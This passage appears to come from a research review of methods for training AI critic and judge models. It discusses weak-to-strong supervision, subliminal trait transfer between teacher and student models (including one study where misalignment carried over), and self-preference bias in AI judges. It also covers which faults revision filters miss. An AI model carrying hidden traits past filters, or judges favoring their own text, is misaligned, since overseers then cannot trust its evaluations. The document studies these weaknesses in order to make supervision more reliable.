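Jin and colleagues present weak critics as a way to supervise models on tasks that are too hard for the supervisor to solve or judge. But the first half of their filter checks whether the revised answer is correct, and a supervisor who could do that for every training question could already judge the tasks. With the same answer key, developers could also train the actor directly by using GRPO to reward correct answers. Jin and colleagues don't compare their method with this one, so we can't tell what the critiques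 add.

They also report no training run without the filter, so the training results don't show how much damage unfiltered critiques would do. Their evidence that critique quality matters comes from tests done without training.

A fairer test would replace the answer key with the weak model's own verdict. Suppose 40 of 100 revised answers are right and the weak model judges 70 percent of answers correctly, whether they are right or wrong. It accepts 28 of the right answers and 18 of the 60 wrong ones, so 61 percent of the answers it keeps are right. That is better than the 40 percent without a filter, but far below the 100 percent an answer key guarantees. The test would show whether the actor still improves with this less accurate filter, which is what matters for supervising stronger models.

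Another gap in the filter is that it doesn't require the first answer to be wrong. Suppose 38 of 100 answers start out right, as on the GPQA test. After revision, 34 of those are still right, and the actor has fixed 6 of the others. If the critiques also seem relevant, 40 pass the filter, and 34 of those concern answers that were already right. Training on these 34 may do no harm, since it can make the actor more confident in right answers, but most of the training examples then don't show how to fix mistakes. RefCritic avoids this by rewarding a revision only when the first answer was wrong.

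There is better evidence that a strong model can learn from a weak one without copying its mistakes, though it comes from labels instead of critiques. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, paired four small models with three larger ones on 15 language tasks. Each small model learned a task from true labels, then labeled new examples to train the larger one. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, above the small models' 79.2. Training the larger models on true labels instead gave 86.3.

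On questions where the small model was wrong but true labels would have taught the larger model the right answer, the larger model still got 71.9 percent right. It also gained more on tasks where the two models made different mistakes. Jin and colleagues always used a critic and an actor from the same model family, so a weak critic from another family might have helped more.

### What students copy from stronger models

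A weaker model doesn't learn all of a stronger model's abilities equally well. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that models trained on the outputs of systems such as ChatGPT copied those systems' style more than their ability. A later review, *Can LLMs be Fooled?* (2024), lists factuality, coding and problem solving among the areas where imitators still fell short. These were early models, but the concern still applies to critics, because a confident tone and a tidy list of faults are easier to imitate than the ability to find faults. Anagent's selection task has a related weakness, since a model can choose correctly just by recognizing Gemini's style.

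Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much of a teacher model's style its students pick up. They had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5 and Llama-3.3 answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. A small text classifier correctly identified a student's teacher 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance.

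A critic trained with SFT on a stronger model's critiques, like the one in ProCrit, is at risk of this kind of copying. Anagent's Critic is less at risk during its selection training because it reads Gemini's critiques but is rewarded for its own reasoning and choices.

### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Students can also pick up traits that a reader wouldn't find in the training text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything except numbers, then fine-tune a student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it may answer that it loves cats.

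Cloud and colleagues found that this largely requires the teacher and student to share a starting model. They argue that when two models start from the same parameters, imitating any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's. Imitating the same numbers should not move a student with different starting parameters toward cats. Gemini and Qwen don't share a starting model, so Anagent's pairing doesn't meet this condition.

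Work from 2026 suggests that the condition is less strict than it first seemed. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small students on numbers from teachers with an animal preference. They counted how often a student's preference ended up stronger than that of every comparison student trained on neutral numbers:

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median rise among those, in points |
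|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models is therefore possible, but rarer and usually much weaker. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast with larger models. After training on a million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen model, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

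The effect can also be fragile. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, it largely disappeared when the student's system prompt differed between training and testing. It also disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues still saw it when they trained all the parameters of a small model.

Traits could still transfer from Gemini to Qwen, because critiques are prose, and prose seems to carry traits across model families more easily than numbers do. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites two 2026 studies that found this. Traits more serious than a preference for cats can also transfer. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that students of a misaligned teacher became more misaligned, though still less misaligned than the teacher.

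### Traits that travel through choices and scores

Some critics learn only from a stronger model's choices or scores, without imitating its text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can pass on a trait this way. A Qwen student wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. The judge was the same model, instructed to love a particular animal, and the preferred list was the one whose probability those instructions raised most.

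The researchers trained one copy of the student on these preferences with DPO and another copy on the reversed preferences. The first copy favored the judge's animal more strongly on 96 percent of questions when the animal was a lion and 82 percent when it was a cat, but only 52 percent when it was a panda. The effect did not appear when the judge had to state its choice in words, as most judge models do. It reappeared for lions and pandas when the judge was more strongly biased.

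*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used GRPO to train small student models that wrote invented syllables or numbers. A judge with a favorite animal scored their outputs. In 17 of the 46 combinations that the researchers could analyze, the student's preferences clearly shifted toward the judge's animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animal names by about 7 percent. The animals that students actually chose changed in only two combinations.

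With a judge from another model family, none of the 46 combinations showed a clear shift. The preference still affected that judge's scores, but the judge favored different strings, which didn't move the student toward the animal. Kim and Choi also made judges prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers. In four of twelve combinations, the preferred trait appeared in the answers of students that had written only syllables or numbers.

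When a critic learns from a judge's scores, a judge from a different model family therefore seems safer than a copy of the critic, though it may still be unfair.

### Judges that favor familiar text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 2,000 news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those by the other models and by people. If two models agreed about the quality of the same two summaries, one written by each, their confidence in their own summaries would add up to 100 percent. It added up to more, so at least one model in each pair favored its own summaries.

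GPT-4 also recognized its own summaries 73.5 percent of the time. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own text, the models' preference for that text rose as they got better at recognizing it. The pattern held after training on unrelated tasks, which is evidence, though not proof, that a model prefers a text partly because it recognizes the text as its own.

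Leaving a model's own text out of its judging doesn't solve the problem, because judges also favor models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the right answers. To measure how alike two models are, they started from a formula that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

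Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often that would happen if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time would match on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82$ percent of questions by chance. If they match on 91 percent, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and its confidence.

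Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Some of this is legitimate, because a capable model and a capable judge will often agree by both being right. But the link remained after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's. Yet the Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 41 percent to the Llama model's 51.

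A model can also come to resemble its judge through training. Li, Sun and colleagues had three teachers, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama, judge their own and each other's students. Between GPT-4o and Gemini, they report a bias toward the judge's own student of 23.6 percent for the Mistral students and 27.9 percent for the Qwen students. With a bias of 24 percent, a student wins roughly 62 percent of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38 percent when the other teacher does. There was almost no bias between GPT-4o and Llama, so the size of the bias depends on which teachers are paired.

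The judges' bias toward their own students' answers seems to come largely from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style while keeping their meaning, the bias between GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. The judges weren't simply recognizing their students, because they couldn't reliably tell which answers came from them. The bias also depended on the training method. It was 23.6 percent when students were trained by SFT on the teachers' text, and 5.2 percent when the teachers only chose between a student's own answers and the student learned through DPO.

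Recent studies mostly find the same favoritism:

- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding who wrote each answer removed only about 8 percent of the bias.
- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that detailed scoring criteria don't remove it either.
- *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that can read images. Gemini-2.5-Pro favored itself relatively strongly, and Qwen-based models tended to favor one another.

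*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of this kind among its three judges. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) also found that capable models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. Harmful self-preference occurred mostly on questions the judge had itself answered incorrectly, and having the judge reason at length before judging reduced it. This is somewhat reassuring when the judge is competent at the task, but a critic is most valuable on the questions that models get wrong.

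### Which errors a revision filter catches

A revision filter usually catches harmful corrections. If a critique leads the actor to replace a correct figure with a wrong one, a unit test or an answer key will reject the revision. The filter can still miss bad advice that the actor did not follow. TAISCORE addresses this problem of misplaced credit.

A revision filter can't catch a fault that the teacher never notices. Suppose the draft about Systems A and B has the wrong figure and also doesn't mention that the two systems took different versions of the test. Gemini corrects the figure but overlooks the versions. The revision is still better than the draft, so Gemini's critique passes the filter and becomes a training example. If Gemini always overlooks this kind of problem, none of the training examples will mention it, however strict the filter is. The omission might lower the revision's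 score, but the filter only checks whether that score is higher than the draft's.

Merging critiques by several models, as MultiCritique does, can catch faults that the teacher alone would miss, if the models don't all miss the same ones. Developers can also insert known faults into drafts, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT, and see which kinds the teacher misses.

A bias that the teacher shares with the scorer also gets through. Let $\Delta q$ be the change in a draft's real quality and $\Delta f$ the change in how familiar its style is to the judge. If the judge gives familiarity a weight of $b$, the change in score is

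$$\Delta S = \Delta q + b\,\Delta f.$$

Suppose a teacher's advice makes a draft slightly worse, so $\Delta q = -1$, but much more like the teacher's own writing, so $\Delta f = 4$. If the judge is from the same family as the teacher and $b = 0.5$, the score changes by $-1 + 0.5 \times 4 = 1$, so the critique passes. Averaging over more revisions wouldn't remove this bias, and the filter would favor critiques that make drafts more like the teacher's writing.

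Anagent largely avoids this problem because its filter rewards similarity to human scientists' text, and there is no obvious reason this would favor Gemini's style. Unit tests are safer still because style doesn't affect their results.

Subliminal traits would also pass the filter if they don't affect the score. A critique can be accurate and useful and still carry a trace of its writer's other preferences. In the original experiments, the number lists still transmitted the trait after everything that wasn't a number had been filtered out. Choosing a teacher from another model family reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Testing the trained critic for unwanted traits is a more direct check than filtering its training data.

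### No stronger critic for the strongest model

The most capable model has no stronger critic to learn from. An equally capable model from another company could still help if it makes different mistakes. But Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. If that continues, critiques from another leading model will become less useful over time.

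That leaves critics that are no better than the actor, with some outside check on their advice. For example, CTRL's critic learned from unit tests and could help GPT-4o, a stronger model.
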